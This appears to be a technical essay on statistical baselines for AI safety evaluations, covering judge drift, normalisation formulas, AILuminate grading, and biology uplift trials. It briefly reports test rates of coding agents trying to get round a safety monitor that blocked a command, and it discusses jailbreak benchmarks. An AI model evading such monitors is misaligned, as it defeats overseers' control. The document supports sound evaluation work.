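HELM's older scores were carried-over baselines. Copying an old score requires no new runs, but the comparison then includes the effects of every change since the old campaign. And if the baseline scored 1.5 points too high by chance, every later model will look 1.5 points safer than it should. When a team can't run the old model again, it can at least relabel the old responses with the current judge, which removes judge drift but not the effects of changes in the harness.

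OpenAI's usual practice is closer to a concurrent baseline. The note quoted earlier, that comparison values come from the "latest versions" of older models, also appears in the GPT-5 card (August 2025), the *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026). Retesting the old models removes much of the drift in the test, although some of the gpt-5.1 scores discussed earlier look like copies. But the latest version may not be the one OpenAI tested at launch, so a change in an old model's score could come from the model or from the test. Using the latest version makes sense for customers choosing between today's models, but to track drift, OpenAI would also need to test a version that never changes.

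The GPT-6 Astra card also shows how quickly a carried-over score can become misleading. One of its tests measures how often a coding agent tries to get round a safety monitor that has just blocked a command. OpenAI reported a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. Nineteen days later, it ran a slightly updated version of the test, and Sol scored 7.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.3% on the updated version, 3.0 points below Sol. Using Sol's old score would have made the gap look like 0.7 points.

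A concurrent baseline also makes it possible to compare models when the test changes. By August 2025, StrongReject, the jailbreak test OpenAI used, had little room left to show improvement, because the unsafe rates for gpt-5-thinking were between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on the category. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with a harder test in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation, and ran GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on it as well. It found a large improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 and a smaller one from 5.2 to 5.4. These comparisons are valid because OpenAI ran all three models on the new test. The new scores can't be compared with the StrongReject scores, because the new test uses different attacks and reports a worst-case success rate.

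#### The Quartet project

Biologists have tested concurrent baselines more thoroughly than AI evaluators have. The Quartet project produced reference samples of DNA, RNA, proteins and metabolites from the cells of a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that laboratories measure one of these samples in every batch and divide each study sample's values by the reference sample's values.

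*Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why this should work. Suppose an instrument's reading equals *k* times the true concentration, and *k* differs from batch to batch. Within one batch, *k* is the same for the study sample and the reference sample, so it cancels when the laboratory divides one reading by the other. The result is the ratio of the true concentrations, which should be the same in every batch.

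The ratio method, which divides each result by the reference, is most useful when batches and groups coincide. Yu and colleagues arranged data from 15 batches so that each batch contained only one of three family members, plus the reference sample. Two common corrections that don't use a reference, one of which subtracts each batch's own average, failed on this arrangement because they removed the real differences between people along with the batch effects. Dividing by the reference worked both on this arrangement and when every batch contained all three people. Zheng and colleagues reached the same conclusions whichever family member they used as the reference. An earlier simulation study by other researchers found that the ratio method also did worse when batches and groups coincided. Yu and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind the simulated data may explain that result.

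If an old model is tested in March and a new one in June, each campaign contains only one of the models. Unless both campaigns also include the same baseline, no statistical method can separate the difference between the models from the difference between the campaigns.

The ratio method can't correct a quantity that is absent from the reference sample, and the same problem arises when a baseline model has no unsafe responses in a category. Nor can a laboratory apply the method to old batches that contained no reference sample. Three reference samples in a batch of 96 add only 3.2% to a laboratory's bill, whereas running a baseline beside a single model roughly doubles a campaign's cost. A change in *k* multiplies all of an instrument's readings by the same factor, but a stricter judge may not do so for every model's unsafe rate.

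### Choosing the baseline model

The safest baseline is an open-weight model that the team runs itself. The team should keep the weight files, their checksums, the chat template and a copy of the serving software, record the numerical precision, and use the same precision and type of processor each time. A dated snapshot on a company's servers is less safe, because the company can change the surrounding system or withdraw the snapshot. But if the tested model runs on a company's servers, the team can't use a local baseline to detect a new filter or a fault there.

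A baseline's unsafe-response rate should have room to rise or fall. If a more lenient judge labels a third fewer responses unsafe, a baseline at 1% goes from three unsafe responses in 300 to two, which nobody would notice, while a baseline at 30% goes from 90 to 60. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises that the concentration in a control sample should be close to the level at which doctors make decisions. For a release limit of 5%, that would mean a baseline near 5%, where drift is harder to see. Two baselines, one near the limit and one between about 20% and 50%, would meet both needs.

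**Similarity to the tested model.** Metrologists call a reference material commutable if measurement methods respond to it as they do to real samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, warn that calibrating with a non-commutable material can add bias and make results less comparable than before. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* describes a Dutch programme that sent laboratories commutable and non-commutable control samples for six enzymes. Depending on the enzyme, results varied between laboratories by 2.2% to 4.9% with the commutable controls and by 4.6% to 10.8% with the non-commutable ones, so much of the apparent disagreement in the second group came from the control samples.

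A baseline model can fail in the same way. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse dangerous requests, but trained GPT-5 to give general help while leaving out dangerous detail. If a new judge began to count general help as unsafe, GPT-5's unsafe rate would rise while o3's might hardly change. A team that used o3 as its baseline would conclude that GPT-5 had become less safe. The baseline should therefore resemble the tested model in how it declines requests, how long its answers are, and whether it reasons or uses tools. A dissimilar model can still be useful for detecting drift, but a team shouldn't use its shift to correct another model's score. The laboratory recommendations similarly allow non-commutable controls for monitoring if they are more sensitive to faults than patient samples are. Even a similar model may not shift in parallel with the tested one, so the team has to check this separately.

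Running more than one baseline helps locate the cause of a shift. If two baselines shift together, the test has probably changed, but if only one shifts, the problem may lie with that model. *Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data* recommends measuring at least three different reference samples twice each to assess a laboratory's quality. For a hosted model, a sensible pair is an open model on the team's own machines, which is stable, and a dated snapshot from the same provider, which runs on the same servers as the tested model.

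#### Prompts that put the baseline at a disadvantage

A baseline model should also be tested on prompts that weren't chosen because it failed on them. OpenAI built the voice tests in the GPT-Live card around cases that its existing voice models handled badly, then used those models for comparison. The jailbreak prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. On the high-risk biology prompts, the unsafe rate was 94.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 2.7% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' poor results are expected because the prompts were developed against them.

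Suppose two models are equally safe, and each always fails on its own randomly chosen 10% of requests. On a test made only of requests the older model fails, the older model would have an unsafe rate of 100% and the newer one about 10%. If GPT-6 Astra's improvement also holds on prompts chosen without reference to either model, selection alone can't explain it, but the gap on the selected prompts still doesn't measure the size of the improvement. A baseline unsafe rate of 94.2% also has almost no room to rise if the judge becomes stricter.

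### Running the baseline and charting its scores

The number of runs needed depends on how small a drift the team wants to detect. Suppose the baseline has an unsafe rate of 30% on 300 prompts and a within-prompt variance of 0.06. The last column gives the drift between two campaigns that the team would have an 80% chance of detecting, with the same number of runs in each.

| Runs per campaign | Standard error of the baseline's score | Detectable drift |
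|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 8 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 0.35 points | 1.4 points |

If the campaign tests several models, the baseline should get more runs than each of them, because an error in its score affects every comparison. If all models' scores, including the baseline's, vary equally between runs, the most efficient ratio of baseline runs to runs per tested model is the square root of the number of tested models. With four tested models, the baseline should get twice as many runs as each of them.

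The order of the runs also matters, because the judge can change during a campaign. Suppose a campaign lasts four days and the judge's provider installs a stricter version halfway through, which adds three points to every model's unsafe rate. If the team runs the baseline on the first two days and the tested model on the last two, the tested model looks three points worse than it is. If the team alternates between them, both rates rise by about 1.5 points and the difference between them stays the same. Laboratories also mix reference samples with the samples they are testing, as Linsinger and colleagues did when they placed 18 reference samples at random among 42 blood samples. For a safety test, the team can send each prompt to both models at about the same time, then shuffle the responses and hide the models' names before the judge sees them.

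A chart of the baseline's score over successive campaigns makes drift easier to see. The centre line is the average score from campaigns that the team trusts, and the warning limits lie two standard deviations on either side. If each campaign has eight runs and its score has a standard error of 0.5 points, the difference between two campaigns' scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With a first score of 30%, the limits for the second campaign are then 28.6% and 31.4%. After nine steady campaigns, the centre line is more certain and the limits narrow to about 29% and 31%. If scores vary more between apparently steady campaigns than the variation between runs would predict, the team should base the limits on that wider variation.

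A stable baseline will fall outside these limits by chance in about one campaign in 20. If two baselines and the stored responses each have an independent chart, at least one of the three will give a false warning in about one campaign in eight. The team should therefore investigate a warning rather than adjust the scores in response. Slow drift can stay inside the limits for a long time, so the team should also look for runs of scores on the same side of the centre line. Any six consecutive scores from a stable baseline have a 1 in 32 chance of all falling on the same side.

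Medical laboratories use similar limits when they change to a new lot of reagent. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* gives a general rule that control samples should stay within two standard deviations of their old target and patient results should change by less than 10%. A team that changes its judge can run both checks by relabelling the stored responses of the baseline and the tested model. But the 10% limit is too strict when the unsafe rate is low. At a rate of 4% over 300 responses, it would allow the number of unsafe responses to change by only one.

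#### Replacing a baseline

Eventually a baseline becomes too different from current models, or the team can no longer run it. Laboratories face the same problem when a reference material runs out. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) advises measuring the old and new materials side by side, with each method in use, before the old one runs out. If the difference is the same for every method, the new material can replace the old one.

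For safety tests, the methods are different combinations of harness and judge. The team runs both baselines through the old and new combinations and checks that the gap between the baselines changes by no more than a set margin. Deprez and colleagues' table calls for ten measurements of each material for an 80% chance of success when the standard deviation is half the margin. If scores from runs of 300 prompts have a standard deviation of one point and the margin is two points, the team therefore needs ten runs of each baseline on each combination.

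Deprez and colleagues also advise against comparing each replacement only with the one before it, because small differences can add up. Five replacements that each introduce a half-point error in the same direction would shift the baseline by 2.5 points, even though each step looked acceptable. The team should keep the original baseline running for as long as it can and compare every replacement with it.

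### Control groups in biological uplift trials

In trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work, the control group is a concurrent baseline because it attempts the same tasks in the same period as the group using AI. Its results show how hard the tasks are for similar people without AI, which can't be learned from the AI group's success rate alone.

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI discusses a randomised trial (Hong et al., *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) in which 153 novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. The control group could use the internet, and the other group also had AI models from several companies. On the main outcome, a sequence of tasks used to build a virus from its genetic code, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the control group. These percentages match 4 of 77 people in the AI group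 and 5 of 76 in the control group.

The trial had so few successes that its results are compatible with a wide range of effects. If those counts are right, Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference in success rates (AI group minus control group) is −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. A separate pooled estimate put the AI group's success at 1.42 times the control group's, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. OpenAI nevertheless considers the trial compelling evidence that GPT-5 did not reach its "High" threshold for biological risk, which requires that a model meaningfully help novices.

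A later trial couldn't safely reuse the 6.6% to save money. If its AI group succeeded 13% of the time, the improvement could come from better models, more skilled recruits, clearer instructions or easier tasks. The models changed even within this trial, because GPT-5 became available partway through. The comparison remained fair because both groups worked during the same period, but its result reflects a mixture of models, not GPT-5 alone.

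The threshold refers to the tools available in 2021, so the trial's control group had to stand in for a 2021 baseline. OpenAI argues that the group's access to search, websites, videos and read-only forums is comparable to what a novice had in that year. OpenAI then used GPT-5 as a baseline for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. The smaller model scored lower on three of four automated biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was also below the threshold. This conclusion relies on automated tests to predict how much a model helps in a laboratory, but the researchers who ran the trial had concluded that there is a gap between test scores and laboratory help.

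## Normalising scores against a baseline

When a baseline model has run in both campaigns, the team has four unsafe rates to combine. It usually calculates a normalised score, which expresses the tested model's rate relative to the baseline's rate in the same campaign. Several formulas do this, and they can give conflicting results because each removes a different kind of batch effect.

All of these normalisation methods need a concurrent baseline, but developers often have only old scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models and finds that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while eight reran the comparison models in one set-up.

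### Four formulas

In the table, *s* is the tested model's unsafe rate and *b* is the baseline's. The last formula uses two baselines, with a lower rate *l* and an upper rate *u*. The final columns apply the formulas to the opening example, in which the tested model's unsafe rate rose from 4% to 7% and the baseline's from 5% to 8%.

| Normalised score | Formula | Batch effect it removes | March | June |
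|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | *s* − *b* | Adds the same number of points to every rate | −1 point | −1 point |
| Ratio | *s* / *b* | Multiplies every rate by the same factor | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Log-odds difference | ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) | Multiplies every model's odds by the same factor | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Two-reference scaling | (*s* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*) | Multiplies every rate by one factor and adds one constant | – | – |

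Both additive and multiplicative batch effects have plausible causes. A judge that starts flagging some harmless responses as unsafe adds roughly the same number of points to every safe model's rate, because nearly all of those models' responses are harmless. A harness that loses one unsafe response in five and counts it as safe multiplies every rate by 0.8.

The log-odds difference is suited to cases where the judge's threshold changes between campaigns. The odds are the number of unsafe responses for each safe one, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. A judge may give each response a harmfulness score and label it unsafe above some threshold. If every model's scores follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with the same spread but a different centre, lowering the threshold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, so the differences between models stay the same.

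The difference between the two models' rates was the same in March and June, but the tested model lost some of its lead when measured by the ratio. The difference is the right measure if the June conditions added three percentage points to every model's rate. If they multiplied every rate by 1.6 instead, the tested model's 7% is slightly worse than the expected 6.4%. There were too few unsafe responses to tell which is true. The 95% interval for the March ratio alone runs from 0.38 to 1.68, treating the two models' results as independent.

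The choice of formula matters more for models whose rates are far from the baseline's. The next table shows three June scores converted to March conditions, using the baseline's rise from 5% to 8%.

| Unsafe rate in June | Corrected by difference | Corrected by ratio | Corrected by log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 7% | 4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 37% | 25% | 29% |

The first row contains an impossible negative rate, which suggests that the batch effect did not add three points to that model's score. Correcting by a ratio can produce rates above 100%. For example, converting a March score of 70% to June conditions would give 112%. Scores corrected on the log-odds scale always stay between 0% and 100%.

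A second baseline can help the team choose how to normalise. If it scored 30% in March, it should score about 33% in June if the conditions added three points, 41% if they multiplied the odds, and 48% if they multiplied the rates. A few runs on 300 prompts are enough to tell these apart. The team can also put both baselines into the two-reference formula, which covers both added points and multiplied rates, so the team doesn't have to choose between those two.

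### Safe rates and unsafe rates

If one model responds safely to 99% of prompts and another to 98%, the ratio of their safe rates is 99/98, or 1.01, so they look nearly identical. But the ratio of their unsafe rates is 1/2, so the first model gives half as many unsafe responses.

The ratio of safe rates also barely changes under a batch effect. If a stricter judge adds one point to both unsafe rates, the safe ratio stays at 1.01 (98/97), while the unsafe ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A stable ratio of safe rates across several campaigns is therefore weak evidence that the test is stable. Differences and log-odds differences don't have this problem, because switching from unsafe to safe rates only reverses their sign.

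*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's safe rate under attack from its baseline safe rate without the attack, and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". The study tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first unmodified and then with jailbreaks applied. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. As ratios, the same results are 9% fewer safe responses or 68% more unsafe ones, so the effect looks much larger when measured by unsafe responses.

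### How judge errors affect each formula

A judge can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of truly safe responses that it labels unsafe. If the model's true unsafe rate is *p*, the observed rate has two parts: the unsafe responses that the judge catches, *dp*, and the safe ones that it wrongly flags, *f*(1 − *p*). Adding them gives

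observed rate = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × *p*

This is a straight line. A perfectly safe model scores *f* and a model that is always unsafe scores *d*. For two models with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the same judge errors, the normalised scores behave as follows:

- If the judge only misses responses (*f* = 0), both observed rates are *d* times the true ones. The factor cancels in the ratio, which stays correct.
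- False alarms add a constant to the top and bottom of the ratio and pull it towards 1. With *d* = 1 and *f* = 2%, true rates of 1% and 4% give observed rates of 2.98% and 5.92%, and the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.50.
- In a difference, the *f* in front cancels. What remains is (*d* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂), the true difference on a smaller scale.
- In two-reference scaling, the subtractions remove *f* and the division removes (*d* − *f*). The result is the tested model's true position between the two references.

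The log-odds difference has no exact cancellation of this kind. At low rates the odds nearly equal the rates, so the log-odds difference is close to the logarithm of the ratio, and false alarms move it towards zero.

The judge from the discussion of human labels shows the effect on a comparison between campaigns. Its detection rate rose from 90% in March to 95% in June, and its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 6%. Suppose the true rates stay at 4% for the tested model, 5% for the baseline, and 2% and 30% for two reference models.

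| | True value | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model's rate | 4% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| Difference from the baseline | −1 point | −0.88 points | −0.89 points |
| Ratio to the baseline | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Position between the two references | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The difference is almost the same in both months because (*d* − *f*) only moved from 0.88 to 0.89. If the judge became so erratic that this factor fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a true difference of ten points would appear as six points instead of nine.

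Two-reference scaling corrects for such a fall, but it also magnifies noise. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their model rankings because it labels almost any answer unsafe and so barely distinguishes between models. For a judge with *d* = 99% and *f* = 95%, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 0.8. Scaling would restore the difference to 20 points but also multiply the random error by 25.

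#### Correcting with known error rates

A team that has estimated *d* and *f* from human labels can also solve for the true rate, *p* = (observed − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). For June this gives (9.56 − 6)/0.89 = 4%, which is correct. But the 6% estimate of *f* came from 12 false alarms among 200 safe responses. Its standard error is 1.7 points, which adds an error of about 1.8 points to the corrected rate. Subtracting a concurrent baseline avoids this error because it doesn't require an estimate of *f*.

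#### When the errors differ between models

These cancellations all assume that *d* and *f* are the same for every model compared. That is doubtful, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite evidence that judges overestimate attack success three- to fourfold, depending on the model under attack.

Unequal judge errors might explain an odd result in the jailbreak benchmark. Three of the five larger models had a negative Resilience Gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including effects of the judge, and they found that language-model judges tend to label safe responses unsafe. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 3% with or without the attack, and the judge flags every unsafe response, but also 8% of the safe answers to plain prompts and 5% of the safe answers to jailbreaks. The observed rates are then 10.8%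 without the attack and 7.9% with it, so the model appears safer under attack.

### AILuminate's grades

The most prominent safety benchmark that normalises its scores is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Its official English test sends a chatbot 12,000 private prompts across 12 hazard categories, and several judge models label the responses. The benchmark converts the unsafe rate into one of five grades, both overall and for each hazard. People use these grades as findings in their own right. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the "Very Good" and "Good" grades of several frontier models as evidence that models do well on safety tests under normal conditions.

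In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) calculate the relative ratio *S\** by dividing the tested system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Unsafe rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | *S\** of 0.5 or less |
| Good | *S\** between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | *S\** from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | *S\** of 3 or more |

MLCommons builds the reference from the two "accessible" models that score best on the benchmark, where accessible means relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference uses the higher (worse) of their two unsafe rates, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible models earn a grade of Good or better.

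MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the official grades, and Gemma 2 9B is the only accessible model graded Very Good. The overall reference rate must therefore have come from the second-best accessible model, and Gemma's rate was at most half as high. If MLCommons had used Gemma's rate as the reference instead, the second-best model would have had a ratio of at least 2 and a grade of Fair or Poor for the same responses.

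#### Does a shared bias cancel?

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. MLCommons designed its judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it raises many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these false alarms matter much less for the grades than for the scores, because the reference system's score has the same bias.

For models about as safe as the reference, dividing by the reference's observed unsafe rate largely cancels the judge's errors. Suppose the reference's true unsafe rate is 2%, and the judge flags every unsafe response but also wrongly flags 1.5% of safe ones. The reference's observed rate is then 3.47%. A tested model that is exactly as safe also scores 3.47%, which gives the correct ratio of 1. Dividing by the true rate of 2% would have given 1.74 and a grade of Fair.

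For other models the bias doesn't cancel, because AILuminate uses a ratio and its judge mostly makes the kind of error that distorts ratios.

| True unsafe rate | True ratio | Correct grade | Observed rate | Observed ratio | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 1.50% | 0.43 | Very Good |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | Very Good | 1.99% | 0.57 | Good |
| 2% | 1.00 | Good | 3.47% | 1.00 | Good |
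| 3.5% | 1.75 | Fair | 4.95% | 1.43 | Good |
| 8% | 4.00 | Poor | 9.38% | 2.70 | Fair |

Every model except one that matches the reference gets a grade closer to the middle than its true rate warrants. To earn Very Good, a model needs an observed rate of at most 1.735%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 0.24%. It therefore has to be about eight times as safe as the reference, although the scale is meant to require only twice as safe.

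No model can reach the Excellent grade in this example, because one that never gives an unsafe response still scores 1.5%. A model can reach Excellent reliably only if the judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The Very Good grade could also become unreachable if the reference becomes safer over time, as MLCommons expects. Once the reference's true rate of unsafe responses falls below about 1.5%, even a perfectly safe model has a ratio above 0.5.

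The 1.5% false-alarm rate and the reference's 2% true unsafe rate are assumptions. How much a real judge distorts the grades depends on its false-alarm rate relative to the reference's true unsafe rate.

MLCommons also says, on its Q&A page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. More prompts average out random errors, but a false-alarm rate of 1.5% adds 1.5 points to a safe model's score whether there are 300 prompts or 12,000.

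Subtracting the false alarms before dividing would fix the ratio. To estimate *f*, the team has people confirm that a set of responses from several models is safe, then measures the share that the judge flags. The corrected ratio is (*s* − *f*)/(*b* − *f*), which for the second row is (1.99 − 1.5)/(3.47 − 1.5) = 0.25. This is two-reference scaling, with the verified responses as a lower reference whose true unsafe rate is zero. A precise estimate of *f* requires many verified responses, and with 1,600 the standard error is 0.3 points. Estimates one standard error too low and too high would give ratios of 0.35 and 0.12, both still Very Good.

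#### Sampling error in a grade

Even a perfect judge would leave some grades uncertain. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers of unsafe responses from the tested model and the reference, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their rates, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√((1 − *p*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)/*x*₂)

With rates of 1% and 2% on 12,000 prompts, the counts are 120 and 240 and the standard error is 0.111. The ratio is 0.50, exactly on the boundary between Very Good and Good. Its 95% interval is 0.50 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.111), or about 0.40 to 0.62. Another sample of prompts could easily produce the other grade. (The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, so pairing the labels could give a narrower interval.)

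The grades for single hazards are much less certain, because each is based on only 1,000 prompts. At the same rates, the model gives 10 unsafe responses and the reference gives 20, and the interval runs from 0.24 to 1.06. A model graded Very Good on a hazard may therefore be no safer than the reference on that hazard.

If the reference score came out 10% too low by chance, all the ratios would be about 11% too high, and every model near a grade boundary would move in the same direction. You couldn't detect this error from a ranking of the models by grade, because their order would stay the same.

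Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a result can span several grades. The ratio and its interval are far more useful than the grades for comparing two campaigns. A model whose ratio rises from 0.49 to 0.51 changes grade, while one whose ratio nearly triples from 0.55 to 1.45 stays Good.

### When subtracting the baseline helps

Subtracting a baseline removes the batch effect but brings in the baseline's own errors. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose a team wants to know how much a model's unsafe rate really changed between two campaigns. Three quantities matter, each of them a variance of the change from one campaign to the next:

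- *V*(batch), for the shift that all models share;
- *V*(specific), for any further shift that affects only the baseline, such as a new judge's particular dislike of its style;
- *V*(noise), for the random variation in the baseline's score. This is twice the square of its standard error, because the baseline runs in both campaigns.

Without a baseline, the measured change contains *V*(batch). Subtracting the baseline's change removes this and puts *V*(specific) + *V*(noise) in its place, assuming that the three are independent. The tested model's own noise and its own specific shift stay in the result either way. Subtraction therefore reduces the error only if

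*V*(batch) > *V*(specific) + *V*(noise)

The table applies this to 300 prompts. The baseline has the same 30% unsafe rate and within-prompt variance of 0.06 as before. The tested model has a within-prompt variance of 0.03 and is run four times per campaign. Each model also has its own shift, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each entry is the standard deviation of the error in the measured change, in percentage points.

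| Standard deviation of the shared shift | No subtraction | Subtraction, 1 baseline run per campaign | Subtraction, 8 baseline runs per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 point | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 points | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 points | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With one baseline run, subtracting the baseline score helps only if the shared shift is typically larger than about 2.2 points. With eight runs, the threshold falls to 1.2 points. If the test is very stable, normalising makes the comparison worse no matter how many baseline runs there are, because extra runs don't remove the shift specific to the baseline.

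There is an option between subtracting everything and subtracting nothing. The fraction of the baseline's change that minimises the error is

*k* = *V*(batch) / (*V*(batch) + *V*(specific) + *V*(noise))

For a shared shift of two points and one baseline run, *k* is 4/(4 + 1 + 4) = 0.44. If the baseline's score rose by three points, the team would subtract 1.3 points from the tested model's rise. The error is then 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 with no subtraction and 2.5 with full subtraction. Full subtraction beats no subtraction exactly when *k* is more than one half. The formula assumes that batch shifts raise scores about as often as they lower them. If the team knows that the judge became stricter, it should estimate the shift from rescored responses instead.

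The variances are hard to estimate. The team can estimate the noise variance from repeated runs, but it needs records from several campaigns to estimate the variance of the shared shift. If the test is shifting, a baseline's scores will vary between campaigns by more than expected from noise alone, and the excess variance estimates *V*(batch) + *V*(specific). With only one baseline, the team can't separate these two terms. As with an equivalence margin, it should choose the formula and the fraction before it sees the tested model's new score.

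The same rule holds for ratios if the team uses the variances of the logarithms of the rates, but low rates then become a serious problem. A baseline with 15 unsafe responses in 300 has a relative standard error of 25%, and dividing by it adds that much uncertainty to the ratio in each campaign, although runs that repeat the same prompts vary less. Dividing by this baseline would be worthwhile only if a shared batch effect changed all the rates by roughly a third or more.

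### Capped ratios and changing references

Published normalised scores often include further steps, such as caps, that make campaigns harder to compare. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it. A good model organism should otherwise resemble the model it came from, so the paper divides its scores on general knowledge and chat quality by the original model's. The ratios are capped at 1.0 because an organism sometimes scores higher than the original.

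The cap suits their purpose, which was to detect damage, but it biases averages downwards. Suppose many organisms are exactly as capable as the original and the ratio has a random error of 5%. About half of the ratios come out above 1 and the cap reduces them to 1, while the low ones stay as they are. The average is then 0.98, which suggests a small loss that didn't happen. (For normally distributed errors, the bias is 0.4 times the standard deviation.)

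A cap can also hide a batch effect. If a model's ratio falls from 1.3 in one campaign to 1.05 in the next, the capped score is 1.0 both times and the result looks reproducible. A team that wants a capped score for a summary should compare campaigns on the uncapped values first and apply the cap last.

Wang and colleagues used fixed endpoints for another of their measures. They asked a language model to tell an organism's written reasoning from the original model's. If the share of correct guesses is *a*, the score is 2(1 − *a*), again capped at 1. A score of 1 means the guesses were no better than chance, and 0 means they were always right. This resembles two-reference scaling, except that the references are theoretical values (50% and 100%) rather than measurements. Fixed references add no noise, but they don't correct for a change of judge, so a better judge would give every organism a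 lower score.

#### Measured references that change

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two-reference scaling with real models. Reflection, which develops the open-weight model Beam, wanted to combine many benchmarks into one number. On each benchmark, it assigned 0 to the performance of a model it aimed to match or exceed and 1 to that of a stronger model that was its current target. It then averaged the scaled scores within categories such as safety, and averaged the categories. It kept values below 0 and above 1, which avoids the problems of capping scores.

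Reflection replaced the upper reference with stronger models during development, and it warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. Suppose the weaker reference has an unsafe rate of 20%, the stronger one 10% and the tested model 12%. The tested model's score is (12 − 20)/(10 − 20) = 0.80. If a model with a rate of 5% replaces the stronger reference, the score falls to (12 − 20)/(5 − 20) = 0.53, although the tested model's rate is still 12%.

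To convert a score on a single benchmark, the team multiplies the old score by the old gap between the references and divides by the new gap (0.80 × 10/15 = 0.53). This doesn't work for an aggregate, because the gap changes by a different factor on each benchmark, so the team has to go back to the individual scores.

Scores also become unstable when the two references have similar unsafe rates. If their rates are 3% and 2%, a model with a rate of 1% scores 2. With 300 prompts, each unsafe response moves that score by a third, and this one benchmark can dominate the average for its category. If each reference is tested on 300 prompts and the results are independent, the gap of one percentage point has a standard error of 1.3 points, so on another sample the "stronger" reference might come out weaker, which would reverse the sign of every score. Reflection states that its confidence intervals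 leave out uncertainty in the references and systematic grading errors, so they may be much too narrow for safety benchmarks with low rates.

#### Bridging runs

When a reference has to change, the team links the old scale to the new one with a bridging run, which tests both references in the same campaign. To convert an old difference, the team subtracts the new reference's unsafe rate from the old reference's and adds the result to the difference. To convert an old ratio, it multiplies the ratio by the old reference's rate divided by the new one's.

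AILuminate grades could need converting between releases, because MLCommons expects better reference models to raise the standard over time. Suppose a model has an unsafe rate of 1.5% and the reference has 2%. The ratio is 0.75 and the model's grade is Good. If a new reference has a rate of 0.9%, the ratio rises to 1.67 and the grade drops to Fair. MLCommons ties every official score to a release of the benchmark, so readers can see that two grades may be on different scales, but this doesn't give them a way to convert one to the other.

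A bridging run also introduces error. With 12,000 prompts, the factor in this example is 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.8. That uncertainty alone means the converted ratio could be between 1.3 and 2.1, so the new grade could be Good or Fair. If the scale changes five times, with a separate, equally precise bridging run each time, the standard error of the logarithm of the combined factor grows from 0.12 to 0.26.

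The factor also depends on the judge. With the 1.5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the observed rates for the two references would be 3.47% and 2.39%, and the factor would be 1.45 instead of 2.2. A team can't use a factor measured with one judge to convert ratios from a campaign that used another, unless it first rescores that campaign's stored responses with the judge from the bridging run.

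## Checking that the baseline shifts with the tested model

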